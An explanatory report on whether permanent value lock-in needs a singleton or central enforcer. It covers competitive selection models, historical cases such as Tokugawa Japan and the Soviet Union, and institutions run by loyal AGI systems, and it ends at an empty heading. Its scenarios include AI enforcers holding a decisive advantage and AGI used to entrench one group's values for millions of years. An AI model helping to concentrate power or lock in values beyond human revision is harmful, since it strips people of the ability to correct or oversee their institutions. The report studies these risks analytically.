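# Whether permanent value lock-in requires a singleton or central enforcer

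## What do "value lock-in" and "singleton" mean?

Value lock-in is an event after which the values held by powerful actors are very likely to stay within a much narrower range for a very long time. The term is common in writing on humanity's long-term future, where "a very long time" means millions of years or more. Some writers think values could last that long only if one actor, or one coordinated system, could suppress every rival. Others think many independent powers could each keep their values through strong defences or unbreakable treaties.

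In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), the writer Holden Karnofsky argues that advanced technology could remove all of the obstacles that kept past emperors and dictators from preserving their societies as they were. Those rulers died, new generations replaced their subjects, they could see only a little of what their subjects were doing, and changes in climate or resources upset their plans. Karnofsky is much less sure that technology would remove competition between societies, because outsiders can still attack a government that has total control at home. He sees three ways in which military competition might still end, only the first of which leaves a single power in charge: one power might pull so far ahead that it takes over, the major powers might divide up the galaxy and commit themselves to staying out of each other's share, or settlements in space might turn out to be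 easier to defend than to attack.

Most of this literature assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Rulers have always had to work through people who age, die and have aims of their own. Software that did the same jobs would not age, and its owners could copy it and check it against the original. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman build their case on this in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They argue that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that competently pursue almost any chosen values for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They discuss only briefly whether anyone would want to do this.

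The other recurring assumption is technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation has invented essentially all important technologies. Inventions have often changed values by changing which values are advantageous. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of agriculture, which led larger groups of people to live close together, favoured hierarchical politics and probably made people more accepting of hierarchy. After maturity, new technologies would no longer change values in this way.

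### Definitions of lock-in

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define global value lock-in as a change in the values that powerful actors might adopt. Before lock-in, powerful actors might end up adopting any of many different values. Afterwards, they all hold values from a much smaller subset, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values outside it. "Unlikely" here means unlikely according to an imagined observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations run their course but still treats things like the weather as random.

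They call lock-in permanent if it lasts until the civilisation ends. They also count lock-in that ends sooner, provided it lasts for millions of years and makes a substantial difference to how good the future is. This answers an objection from the economist Robin Hanson (2022), who points out in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that even a power that dominated Earth's civilisation would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years, so "forever just isn't at issue". Lock-in that lasted until then would still be long enough to count.

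The definition doesn't specify how many powerful actors there are or whether they agree with one another. Ten powers with ten different, unchangeable creeds would satisfy it, as long as many more creeds had a chance beforehand. Finnveden and colleagues also use a broader notion of lock-in that covers any important feature of the long-term future. One of their examples is a world in which independent groups send colonists in different directions until global coordination becomes permanently infeasible, locking in the absence of any central power.

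Older definitions of lock-in focus on what people are able to change. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes by which aspects of the future get locked in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form. He considers key aspects of a civilisation's future locked in when they are "almost impossible to change". The EA Forum wiki entry *Value lock-in* similarly describes values that "can no longer be altered".

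It is hard to say for whom change is impossible. Suppose a government has an AGI enforce a rule that digital minds (minds that run on computers, whether copies of human brains or AI systems) have no claim to moral concern. The AGI has all the power it would need to repeal the rule, but it never will, because its designers built it to disfavor repeal. It is unclear whether repeal then counts as impossible. Finnveden and colleagues reject Ord's definition because of cases like this. The definition requires deciding which entities count as having which options, and there is often no good way to decide that for entities made to dislike certain changes.

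The philosopher William MacAskill has much the same worry about the term "lock-in" in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), because it suggests a state that society cannot escape. In some of the cases that most concern him, the people in power could change course at any time but will not. He therefore prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" for effects that could easily have failed to occur, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifespan, and that predictably change how good the future is in expectation. He still calls the definition of lock-in by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman the best one he knows, and says that under it, lock-in is just a large amount of predictable path-dependence, with no sharp boundary. If either the United States or China became the world's dominant power after building superintelligence, its system of government might later change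 dramatically, but which country had become dominant could still matter enormously.

In a dispute about enforcers, it is safer to define lock-in by likelihood, because a definition that requires only that the values will probably last leaves open why they last. If values count as locked in only when people cannot change them, then something must be stopping the people who would like to, and an enforcer is the obvious candidate.

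### Hard freezing and partial entrenchment

The likelihood definition has a drawback, which Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge. It covers both a rash decision to fix somebody's current best guess about how society should look and a thoughtful society that has reflected for so long that it will probably never change its mind, though it remains willing to. These cases deserve different names. Hard freezing is lock-in that fixes specific values so that no ordinary process can revise them. Partial entrenchment is a lasting advantage for some values that persuasion, bargaining or changed circumstances could still undo.

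Whether lock-in requires a singleton depends largely on what becomes fixed. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes distributions of power, values or institutional arrangements becoming effectively permanent. Its examples include a permanent world government and decisions about the legal rights of digital beings. The exclusion of digital minds could last for millions of years under any of the following arrangements.

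| What becomes fixed | Why digital minds stay excluded | What could still end the exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| A rule | A constitution denies them any standing, and AGI systems enforce it | Nothing inside the system |
| A ruler | An immortal dictator thinks that they do not matter | The dictator's change of mind, or decision to give up power |
| A distribution of power | Groups that reject their claims hold most of the territory | Persuasion, or trade and gifts of territory |
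| A procedure for revision | Voters keep choosing to exclude them | A later vote |

Only the constitutional rule is firmly fixed, but the boundaries can shift. MacAskill expects that people will one day be able to edit their own preferences precisely, including the wish to keep a preference. A dictator who made such an edit would make a personal opinion as rigid as the constitution. Protecting the voting procedure also carries a risk. Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good to make an institution stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection, but that this might take some of the same methods as locking in particular values. Someone who could protect a voting procedure for a million years could probably protect particular values for that long too.

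Lock-in can also be limited to one territory. A single country could use AGI to freeze a constitution that excludes digital minds while its neighbours continue to debate the question. On MacAskill's account, this becomes indefinite lock-in only if the country eventually dominates the world or keeps a stable share of global power. Until then, the exclusion is fixed only within that country's borders, and global value lock-in, which concerns all powerful actors, has not occurred.

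How firmly a rule is locked in also depends on who could undo it. Lock-in is strongest when nobody can repeal the rule. If a hundred specific people can repeal it, the rule is secure against everyone else but depends on those hundred continuing to support it. If only conquest by an alien civilisation could end a rule, the rule still counts as locked in until that happens, because conquest is not an ordinary process of revision.

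Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes a scheme that does not fit neatly into either category. Every probe that leaves the solar system would carry a superintelligent enforcer, the nightwatchman, which would keep a decisive strategic advantage in any colony the probe founded. It would enforce a short universal code that protects property rights and forbids destroying the universe or creating astronomical suffering. Otherwise the colonists would govern themselves. The essay calls the proposal a lock-in event, but a vote could add prohibitions to the code, and the nightwatchmen might switch themselves off once the galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another.

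The enforcers' supremacy is firmly locked in for as long as they run, but the code they enforce can be legitimately revised, and each colony chooses most of its other values. The fate of digital minds would depend on how the code was drafted. If it counted their suffering, no colony could torment them on a vast scale. Otherwise, each colony could treat them as it liked, and their exclusion would be part of universal law, removable only through the agreed amendment procedure.

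### Singletons

In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. He took the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member. The agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

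Bostrom's singleton could take many forms, including a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that nothing else could threaten. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept the same fundamental values, he would count those values and cultures together as an "agency" and hence as a singleton. He says the same of a moral code whose followers give one another preferential treatment, provided it prescribes enough to coordinate behaviour across world society. Once enough agents followed such a code and could monitor and enforce compliance, the rest might find it in their interest to join.

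Whether something is a singleton depends on who else is within reach. A government of the whole Earth is not a singleton if it can reach independent space colonies or aliens. Several singletons can exist in one universe if they are too far apart to affect each other.

A singleton does not have to be uniform. Bostrom compares it to a liberal democratic state, where many people pursue their own goals. A superintelligent singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life, acting only to maintain a few background conditions such as basic security. One province under it could grant digital minds full rights while another refused.

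A singleton does not guarantee lock-in. A democratic world republic, for example, could reverse its policy on digital minds at every election. But a singleton faces no outside pressure. A state that stagnates today may lose ground to competitors, be invaded, lose people to emigration or learn from more successful neighbours. Bostrom notes that none of this would protect people living under a singleton that had gone bad. He thinks a singleton might be perpetually stable once formed, if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent challenges from within.

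Careless definitions can settle in advance whether lock-in requires a singleton. Jess Riedel's *Value lock-in notes* (2021) defines values as locked in when there is an AGI singleton whose values do not change over time. If that is what the term means, lock-in requires a singleton by definition, and we learn nothing about the future from saying so. A very broad definition of a singleton has nearly the same effect. If any set of actors with matching values counts as one agency, then any worldwide agreement on a value is already a singleton, whether or not anyone can enforce it. Whether a system of treaties between rivals counts as a singleton also depends partly on how much coordination the term covers.

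### The question about enforcement

In this report, a central enforcer is an actor, or a jointly built system, that can suppress rivals throughout the domain in which the values hold. Definitions alone do not settle whether permanent value lock-in requires a central enforcer. One kind is what Finnveden and colleagues call a dominant institution, which has uncontested military and economic power and aims to keep it.

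Suppose that a remote settlement recognises the claims of digital minds and begins to gather the means to impose its view on its neighbours. The domain has a central enforcer if something could stop the settlement wherever in the domain it lay, even if that enforcer has never had to act. If the settlement faces only the separate fortifications of each neighbour, the domain has no central enforcer, however ruthlessly each neighbour polices its own people. It is then a multipolar world, in which several independent actors hold power and none can command the rest. A central enforcer does not have to be in one place. The nightwatchmen have no capital, since news of a violation in another galaxy could take millions of years to arrive, but they count as a central enforcer because they share a design and a mandate and together cover every colony.

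Some values could last without protection. Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes evolutionary futures, in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Assadi suggests that if technological progress eventually stops, competition might settle into a stable equilibrium in which the same practices stay advantageous and dominant indefinitely. If societies that exploit digital minds outgrow societies that respect them, the exclusion of digital minds could last forever without anyone defending it. That would easily meet the likelihood definition of lock-in. The claim that lock-in needs an enforcer is therefore interesting only for values that competition would otherwise erode.

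Lock-in may also need an enforcer at some stages but not others. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which a world government that is secure for ten years uses that time to secure itself for another twenty, then forty, and so on. The early steps can be modest and can come long before anyone dominates the world. He suggests that the American founders may turn out to be an example. They wrote liberal values into a constitution, and those values have gained power for more than 250 years. If the United States reached superintelligence first and built AGI-enforced institutions on those values, they might last for an extremely long time. There was no worldwide enforcer when that process began, though one might well exist by the end.

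A dominant power could also come first, send out colonies that all carried the same stable values, and then lose touch with them. Finnveden and colleagues think that each colony could keep those values even if it were too far away to communicate with the others. In that case, a central enforcer would be needed only until the colonies left.

The last distinction, between what is sufficient for lock-in and what is necessary, is the easiest to overlook. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a dominant institution with loyal AGI systems could preserve its values. They say they assume a singleton-like entity to show that stability is feasible in at least that case, and that such an entity may prove unnecessary in practice. They suggest that values might stabilise by default given technological maturity, human immortality, cheap and reliable ways to give AGI systems any goal, and AGI systems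 that are equally effective whatever their ultimate goals. Their argument, if it succeeds, shows that an enforcer would be sufficient for lock-in, but it does not support the claim that one is necessary.

One workable multipolar arrangement would refute the stronger claim that hard freezing requires a central enforcer. Assadi lists three things that could in principle hold back competitive pressure: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defenders. Assadi finds it hard to see how humanity could choose its future without at least one of them, but this makes none of the three necessary by itself. Being able to choose a future also doesn't guarantee that values will freeze, since a world free of competitive pressure might choose to keep revising them. Defending the stronger claim therefore requires showing that secure borders and coordination without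 a common enforcer would both fail at some point in millions of years.

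## Why would frozen values fail unless someone suppresses their rivals?

The usual answer is that competition would wear them down. A society that freezes its values cannot drop a practice that turns out to be a disadvantage, while its rivals can. That may matter little for a few decades, but over a million years some rival will probably find a way to grow faster or fight better. The frozen society will then have to adapt, shrink or die unless somebody can stop that rival.

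The argument has five premises:

1. Values vary. Different groups hold different values, and new variants keep appearing.
2. Groups pass their values on to children, converts, copies or successor institutions.
3. Some values help their holders grow faster or win more conflicts, and the frozen values are not the most helpful ones.
4. Groups can contest resources, either by taking them from one another or by reaching unclaimed ones first.
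5. Nobody stops the winners.

If all five hold for long enough, the frozen values will govern a negligible part of the world, or none of it. People who think freezing values requires a central enforcer believe the first four hold in almost any long future, and conclude that only an enforcer could prevent this. Anyone who disagrees has to explain how one of those four could stay false for millions of years.

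Even a society that copies its own values perfectly can be outcompeted, because its rivals' values still vary and some may work better. This argument applies only to values that put their holders at a disadvantage, so it doesn't apply to a creed that prizes expansion for its own sake.

### Bostrom's case for a singleton

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, imagines a future in which people can upload their minds to computers. Some uploads find it more efficient to hand parts of their thinking to specialised modules, and those who hand over the most do best. The process could end in a rich and technologically advanced economy with no conscious beings left in it. In a milder scenario the workers stay conscious, but the most successful do nothing except drab, repetitive work. Bostrom calls the losers "eudaemonic" agents, conscious beings who spend some of their resources on things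 like friendship, games and art.

One remedy would be to prevent the ruthless variants from arising. Error-correcting codes could make the copying of software minds almost perfect, so random mutation need not be a problem. But new variants can also come from learning, growing up, or combining modules in new ways, and preventing all of these might require banning all experimentation. Prevention would also come too late, because some people alive today would happily make many copies of themselves and give up leisure if it helped them spread, and their copies would come to dominate.

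The other remedy is for a government to tax outsourced thinking and subsidise eudaemonic minds until those minds can compete within its borders. But a country with this policy produces less than a neighbour without it, so selection then acts between countries instead of between individuals. The subsidising country becomes marginal, disappears or repeals the policy. Its leaders might repeal it early if they foresee this. Only a singleton, a power with no outside competitors, could keep the subsidy going indefinitely.

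Bostrom also asks whether secure property alone might let eudaemonic agents survive, and gives three reasons for doubt. Powerful rivals might rob the agents, openly or by influencing governments. The agents' own values might change over very long periods. And if many people want eudaemonic life to survive but each can contribute only a little, each may leave it to the others.

Bostrom then concedes that even an all-out war for resources need not end in the extinction of eudaemonic agents. They could join alliances, and advanced minds might be able to prove that they had bound themselves to an alliance forever. Those who had joined the winning side would then be permanently safe. Bostrom counts the victorious alliance as a kind of singleton, since it could enforce basic laws on its members, and he counts a stable alliance of leading powers as one too.

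Bostrom's conclusion that only a singleton could control evolution is weaker than it sounds, because his argument rules out only a world in which each power sets its policy independently. Powers could still restrain one another with nobody in command. The argument also assumes that more productive powers will keep gaining control of resources, but a country with impregnable borders might have no reason to fear losing its own. Bostrom presents the whole argument as conditional and says that we do not know whether competition would lead to these outcomes by default.

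### How fast would frozen values lose ground?

A simple model shows how small a disadvantage can be and still matter. Suppose that everyone else's resources grow at a rate *g* each year, while those of the people with frozen values grow at *g* − *s*. The handicap *s* is the price of keeping the values. Define the odds as the resources behind the frozen values divided by all other resources. After *t* years,

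odds(*t*) = odds(0) × e^(−*st*).

The shared growth rate *g* cancels out, so the odds don't depend on how fast the world economy grows. A 99% share means odds of 99 to 1, and the two sides reach parity when *st* equals the natural logarithm of 99, about 4.6.

| Handicap per year | Years to fall from 99% to 50% | Years to fall from 99% to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 460 | 920 |
| 0.1% | 4,600 | 9,200 |
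| 0.01% | 46,000 | 92,000 |
| 0.0005% | 920,000 | 1.8 million |

If rivals start with one hundredth of the world's resources, a group with frozen values can keep at least half for a million years only if its annual growth rate is less than about 0.0005 percentage points below theirs. A bigger head start helps little, because rivals who started with one millionth would need only three times as long to catch up.

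A group's share of the world's wealth can shrink even as the group gets richer. If the world economy grew 3% a year and people with frozen values grew one percentage point more slowly, they would become nearly ten thousand times richer during the 460 years in which their share fell from 99% to half. Bostrom distinguishes two ways a group can be outcompeted: it can lose what it has and die out, or it can survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, as an ever smaller fraction of the whole. He regards both as disasters, because the second still wastes resources that could have gone to better uses. The difference matters greatly for lock-in, because a group that kept its own planet forever while others filled the rest of the galaxy would have frozen its values only at home.

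The model assumes a constant handicap, but no real handicap would stay constant for a million years. The damage depends on the handicap's total over time, so a 5% handicap that lasted 92 years would do as much damage as a 0.01% handicap that lasted 46,000 years. If the handicap then vanished, neither side would gain on the other from then on. Frozen values might therefore survive a period of losing ground to rivals, provided it ended soon enough.

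Differences in growth would probably also end, because every group would eventually run out of room. If one group outgrew another by 1% a year for a million years, the ratio between them would change by a factor of more than 10^4,300, which far exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe. Bostrom notes that even a civilisation spreading in all directions at the speed of light would gain new resources only in proportion to the square of the time elapsed, while an unchecked population can grow exponentially.

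Once growth had stopped, a group could gain only what another group lost through war, theft or trade. The third premise would then hold only if some values still helped their holders to gain resources from others. The handicap *s* would become the net rate at which people with frozen values lost resources to others. If their holdings were also secure, the fourth premise would fail as well, because there would be nothing left to contest, and each group's share would stay the same whatever values its rivals held.

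If a frozen society's territory were secure but growth continued, the society would be only partly protected. Nobody could take its territory, but faster rivals could still claim everything outside it.

### The race for unclaimed space

Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models such a race. Colonists land at an "oasis", such as a star, build up their resources, and launch "seeds" towards other oases. The first seed to arrive gets the oasis. Hanson assumes that colonists' values differ or can change, that each colony decides for itself how to expand, and that nobody enforces property rights in empty oases.

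It follows, he argues, that if colonists at the front of the wave could keep pace with it and also multiply, some of their descendants could give up a little of that multiplication for extra speed. Those descendants would pull ahead and become the new front. This can go on until, on average, only one of all the seeds that leave an oasis survives to found another colony. The first colonists may have cared about art, religion or science, but the colonists at the front will end up being those who use everything they have to reach the next oasis at the highest speed they can sustain.

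A late enforcer would struggle to stop this. In the mailing-list thread *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) argued that property rights could only slow the colonization wave, so anyone who ignored them would get ahead of it. The effort needed to catch the offenders would rise roughly exponentially with their lead. If that is right, a government that waits for the first violation might never catch up, so it has to establish control before the colonists leave or travel with them.

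It is less clear how much the race would affect everyone else. In the same thread, the programmer Wei Dai suggested that the pressure might apply only at the borders, leaving each region's interior mostly unaffected. Hanson (1998) doubted that the interior would stay untouched for very long, but said it would take a model to tell. The number of generations also matters. Hanson's colonists take many short hops, which gives selection many chances to act. *Space races*, a later paper on settling the universe quickly, notes that colonists who made very long journeys would go through few generations and so might face different competitive pressures.

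The model is a good argument that people with frozen values would lose an unregulated race for empty territory if those values slowed them down at all. It is a much weaker argument that a settled society would lose the territory it already had. Hanson (2008) later wrote that the outcome would depend on how strongly our descendants coordinated their behaviour during a crucial era.

### Three ways to stop the competition

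The three things that Assadi thinks could hold back competition work in different ways.

A world government could ban a practice even if it made people richer or better at fighting, and it would have the force to make the ban stick. The sociologist Max Weber defined a state as a community that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate violence within a particular territory. Assadi adapts this definition by dropping the territorial limit. Such a government would also have to last, and even a million years is only a small part of the time for which the Earth can still support life.

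Strong coordination could stop the winners with no one in charge. Assadi's example is the fishery at Alanya in Turkey, which the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied. In the 1970s the fishers there agreed to limit the number of licences and divided the water into numbered spots. They drew lots for their starting places and moved along by one spot every day, so everybody had a turn at the good ones. They watched one another, and no outside power had to step in. This shows that restraint does not always require a ruler, but whether many rival powers could manage anything similar for a million years is a much harder question.

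If defenders had a strong advantage, nobody would have to stop a faster-growing rival, because the rival could not use its wealth to take anything. Before ships could reach the Andaman Islands, in the Indian Ocean, the people there could keep living as hunter-gatherers, as some still do, no matter how many farmers lived on the mainland.

Only a world government is clearly a central enforcer. Coordination might produce one if the members built a joint force that could stop any of them, but the fishers of Alanya built no such force. It can be hard to tell coordination from a single government. Assadi, for example, is unsure whether the United States was one state or several under the Articles of Confederation, from 1781 to 1789. A defensive advantage involves no enforcer. Bostrom uses "singleton" so broadly that the term obscures these differences.

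Each of the three has to hold in more than one encounter. Assadi, crediting Lukas Finnveden, notes that the problem would recur whenever civilisations from different planets met.

### Farming and foraging

Assadi's main historical example, the spread of agriculture, fits the premises closely. Farming yields more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farmers could support larger populations. As those populations grew and competed with foragers for land, the farmers tended to win. Foragers had to move away, take up farming or die. After thousands of years, nearly everyone was a farmer, although early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the foragers they replaced.

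Few people would probably have chosen farming, but the evidence about their preferences is limited. In Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, an interview about the paper, Assadi concedes that early farmers left no memoirs saying they disliked farming but had no better option. The spread of farming is still strong evidence that an advantage in numbers can overwhelm a way of life across whole continents when nobody can prevent it. The Andaman Islands were an exception because farmers could not get there to compete, as the argument predicts.

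The spread of agriculture is weaker evidence about hard freezing, because foragers had no way to fix their values or defend a continent against larger populations. It shows what happened to an unprotected way of life, but not how a society would fare if it had planned for competition from the start.

### Japan and the gun

Japanese armies used guns heavily in the civil wars of the sixteenth century. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, the country largely gave them up as weapons, although farmers kept some to drive animals off their crops. A United States fleet arrived in 1853, fifteen years before the shogunate fell, and the government began to re-equip with firearms, presumably because it feared a conflict with well-armed foreigners. The report by Finnveden and colleagues for Forethought takes this case from Jared Diamond's *Guns, Germs, and Steel*.

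A country that neglects the best available weapon is at a disadvantage if it has to fight. Japan avoided the consequences for about two and a half centuries because it had two kinds of protection. The shoguns could suppress challengers within the islands, which made them a central enforcer there, and distance and the sea kept foreign rivals away. This second protection failed when a foreign navy became able to arrive in strength.

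The case supports the claim that an enforcer can sustain a disadvantageous practice, but only as far as its power reaches. It also shows that natural defences can partly replace an enforcer for a long time, then fail because of an invention made elsewhere. That danger would shrink at technological maturity, when no such inventions remained to be made.

### The Soviet Union and its richer neighbours

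In highlights from his chapter *The Totalitarian Threat* that he posted on Econlib (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan describes a dilemma for totalitarian rulers. To last, a regime must hand power to successors who still believe in it. But if freer countries exist, the regime must let its future leaders learn from them or fall dangerously behind, and what those leaders learn may destroy their faith. Caplan concludes that the great political danger is movement towards world government, because a regime with no outside world would not face this choice. In a passage that Assadi quotes, he adds that stagnation might even make such a government more stable.

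In the same Forethought report, Finnveden and colleagues summarise his view that Soviet party members lost faith in their own system because people in non-totalitarian societies were obviously "richer and happier". The timing fits reasonably well. *How the Soviet Elite Lost Faith in Socialism in the 1980s* (Popov, 2014) describes Soviet progress in catching up with the West as extremely impressive until the 1970s. Party members seem to have lost faith after the catching up stopped, which suggests that they did so because of how the country compared with its rivals.

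The Soviet Union's leaders changed their minds, partly because of what they saw elsewhere. This differs somewhat from the process in the model, since no rival outgrew the Soviet Union and then took its territory. Competition can therefore erode values through example as well as through conquest, and strong borders would not prevent erosion by example. A world enforcer could protect a regime from this, but successors whom no foreign example could persuade would protect it just as well.

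In later writing, Caplan (2010) argues that Stalin, in Gorbachev's place, would have murdered a few million people and would still be in power, like Kim Jong Il. On that view, Western wealth brought down the Soviet system only because its last leaders were too mild to resist. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* likewise interprets Caplan as saying that totalitarian regimes ended through military defeat or a change of leader, with news of better-off outsiders playing a part.

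North Korea has fallen far behind South Korea economically but has so far kept its territory, which is a problem for the view that richer neighbours must win. Assadi puts its economy at about a twentieth of the size of South Korea's, but it has nuclear weapons and enough artillery to devastate Seoul. Its survival over a few decades is weak evidence about what would happen over a million years.

Caplan thinks a permanent world tyranny is unlikely. In his chapter, quoted on Econlib (2008), he gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years.

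### Unified China and divided Europe

If rivals force change, a large empire without serious rivals should change less than a group of competing states. Historians and economists have long debated whether the histories of China and Europe fit this pattern. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that Europe benefited greatly from its failure to rebuild a single empire after the fall of Rome, because competition among its many states helped bring about modern economic growth. China, by contrast, repeatedly reunified.

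*Unified China and Divided Europe* (Chiu Yu Ko, Mark Koyama and Tuan-Hwee Sng, 2018) argues that China faced one severe threat, from the steppe to its north, which favoured a single large state, while Europe faced smaller threats from several directions and stayed divided. Unity had mixed effects in this account. It allowed China to tax its people lightly, and China's population grew faster than Europe's in peacetime, but China was also more vulnerable to occasional disasters.

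Other historians doubt that political unity explains much. Kenneth Pomeranz argues in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that the richest parts of China were about as prosperous as the richest parts of Europe until the late eighteenth century, and that Britain then pulled ahead largely because of conveniently placed coal and access to the resources of the Americas. India also counts against the theory, because it was divided for much of its history and did not industrialise first. The Song dynasty, one of the most inventive periods in Chinese history, could support either view because it was a large empire but had powerful rival states on its northern border.

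Even if Scheidel is right, the comparison provides only modest support for the claim that lock-in requires an enforcer. It mostly concerns growth and invention, and offers little direct evidence about whether a unified empire kept its values fixed. China was also never free of outside competition. The Mongols and later the Manchus conquered it, and in the nineteenth century European navies forced it to accept their terms.

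### Costly practices that have lasted

Many practices that look disadvantageous have also survived. Assadi points out that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and more of it could make them richer. Some constitutions and many features of the world's religions have lasted for centuries without any obvious competitive advantage. These cases raise the question of why selection hasn't removed such practices if it is as powerful as the argument assumes.

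Assadi argues that selection has not had enough time. The practice best suited to one level of technology needs a long period at that level to spread and displace the alternatives. In recent centuries, technology has changed so quickly that practices keep having to compete under new conditions. If progress slows or stops, the best-suited practices could have time to displace the others.

Wealth may also have given people a temporary reprieve. In the interview for Hear This Idea, Assadi explains that most people now live well above subsistence because economies have grown faster than populations. This surplus lets them ban useful technologies or have no children. But the laws of nature probably limit how efficiently anyone can do a task, so growth should eventually slow. If populations kept growing, the surplus would disappear. Software minds could eliminate it very quickly, since a population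 of uploads might double within days.

This answer is reasonable but weaker than it seems. Once technological progress ended, selection would have more time but much less to act on, because no new inventions would upset the balance between attack and defence, and growth would be near its limits. If defenders had the advantage by then, extra time would not help their rivals.

The lasting religions are weaker counterexamples than they appear, because some of their rules help them spread. Bostrom mentions the Hutterites, a Protestant sect that opposes birth control and whose women had nine children on average. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, contrasts Catholicism, which forbids contraception but allows children, with the Shakers, who forbade procreation and have almost died out.

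The historical record is too short to show whether slow selection would eventually eliminate frozen values. Over 2,000 years, a net handicap of 1% a year would cut a religion's size relative to its rivals by a factor of nearly 500 million, so the religions that survive cannot have had one that large. But a handicap of 0.001% a year would cut it by only 2%, which no historian could detect. Over a million years, the same handicap would cut it about 22,000-fold. The survival of disadvantageous practices for centuries is therefore good evidence against rapid selection, but almost no evidence about selection slow enough to matter only on the timescale of lock-in.

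Tomasik urges caution about theoretical arguments of this kind, because it is often easy to construct convincing ones for opposite conclusions. He also observes that human values have changed a great deal even though selection on them is fairly weak at present. Much of that change comes from social dynamics that favour no one in particular, so suppressing every rival would not stop it.

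## Would a single dominant institution be enough to freeze values?

A single dominant institution might be enough, but only if it could also control change within itself. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make the most detailed case that it could, in their report for Forethought. They imagine an institution without serious rivals that can build as many loyal AGI systems as it needs. They are confident that it could store its values and defeat any challenger on Earth, but less sure that its AI systems would stay loyal for millions of years.

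### Preserving the values

Written rules preserve values badly because nobody can ask a dead author about cases they never considered. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of the Bible, whose writers left too little detail for us to work out what they would have thought about dilemmas created by new technologies.

An institution with AGI could instead store whole minds, which might be emulations of the founders' brains or AI systems that had questioned the founders at length about difficult cases. Suppose the founders of a world government adopt a constitution under which digital minds have no claim to moral concern. Centuries later, a woman replaces half of her brain with computer hardware. The constitution's text may not settle whether she still counts as a person, but a stored mind could study her case and give a ruling.

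The stored minds must not decay, but computer memory suffers small random faults that would add up over a million years. The simplest remedy is to keep several copies and, wherever they disagree on a bit, reset it to the majority value. The chance that random faults corrupt most of the copies falls exponentially as the number of copies grows, and more efficient error-correcting codes achieve the same reliability with much less storage.

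Running a mind is harder than storing it, because a fault in one step of a computation can spoil every later step. The institution could perform each step on several machines and pass on the most common answer. A computation of *w* steps would then need a number of operations proportional to *w* log *w*, which is manageable even for very long computations. These methods require digital data and assume that faults occur independently, so they cannot protect a computer from a meteor strike.

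Even a perfectly stored mind may change its views once it runs and starts to learn. The institution would therefore leave the originals untouched and start fresh copies whenever a hard question arose. In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. The fresh copies would still have to learn about the case, and a slanted briefing could sway them. To reduce that risk, the institution could give each copy the evidence and arguments in a different order, let the copies compare their views, and take a majority vote.

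Voting works very well against independent mistakes. Suppose that each judge misreads the constitution in 1% of cases. A panel of three gets a case wrong only if at least two of its members do, which happens with probability

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

or about 0.03%. A panel of five errs in about 0.001% of cases.

But copies of one mind also share its blind spots. Suppose that a further 0.1% of cases mislead every copy in the same way.

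| Number of judges | Error rate with independent mistakes only | Error rate with an added shared error of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.13% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.101% |
| 7 | 0.00003% | 0.10003% |

Adding more copies cannot bring the error rate below 0.1%, because they all share a blind spot. If the government put one constitutional question to a panel of five every century, it would ask 10,000 questions in a million years. The shared blind spot would produce about ten wrong rulings in that time, whereas independent mistakes alone would have about a 10% chance of producing even one.

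Ten wrong rulings might not matter much. A mistake about the woman's brain need not affect the next case, because fresh copies with no memory of hers would decide it. A ruling that let the government replace the stored originals would be far more dangerous, because it could change every later ruling.

### Surviving disasters and coups

The institution would keep its stored minds, and everything else it needed to rebuild, at many sites across the Earth and eventually in space, so only a global disaster could destroy it. Ord estimates the existential risk to humanity from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 this century. If that risk stayed constant, humanity would have only a 37% chance of surviving it for a million years. Finnveden and colleagues expect an AI civilisation to do much better. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten life worldwide mainly by filling the sky with dust, which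 kills plants and the animals that eat them, but machines could run on nuclear power until the dust settled.

Past regimes also depended on soldiers and officials who could launch a coup or decline to stop one. Longer lives for rulers would not have solved this problem. According to an analysis by Anders Sandberg, cited by Finnveden and colleagues, the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. The institution Finnveden and colleagues imagine would give loyal AGI systems every essential job, including military command, energy production and administration.

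Nobody yet knows how to make AGI reliably loyal. Finnveden and colleagues argue that a dominant institution would face an easier version of the problem than a company or country with competitors would. It would need only human-level systems, and their values would only have to be close enough to the founders'. It could also use slow and expensive methods, because it could forbid everyone else from building anything better.

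### What the institution would have to control

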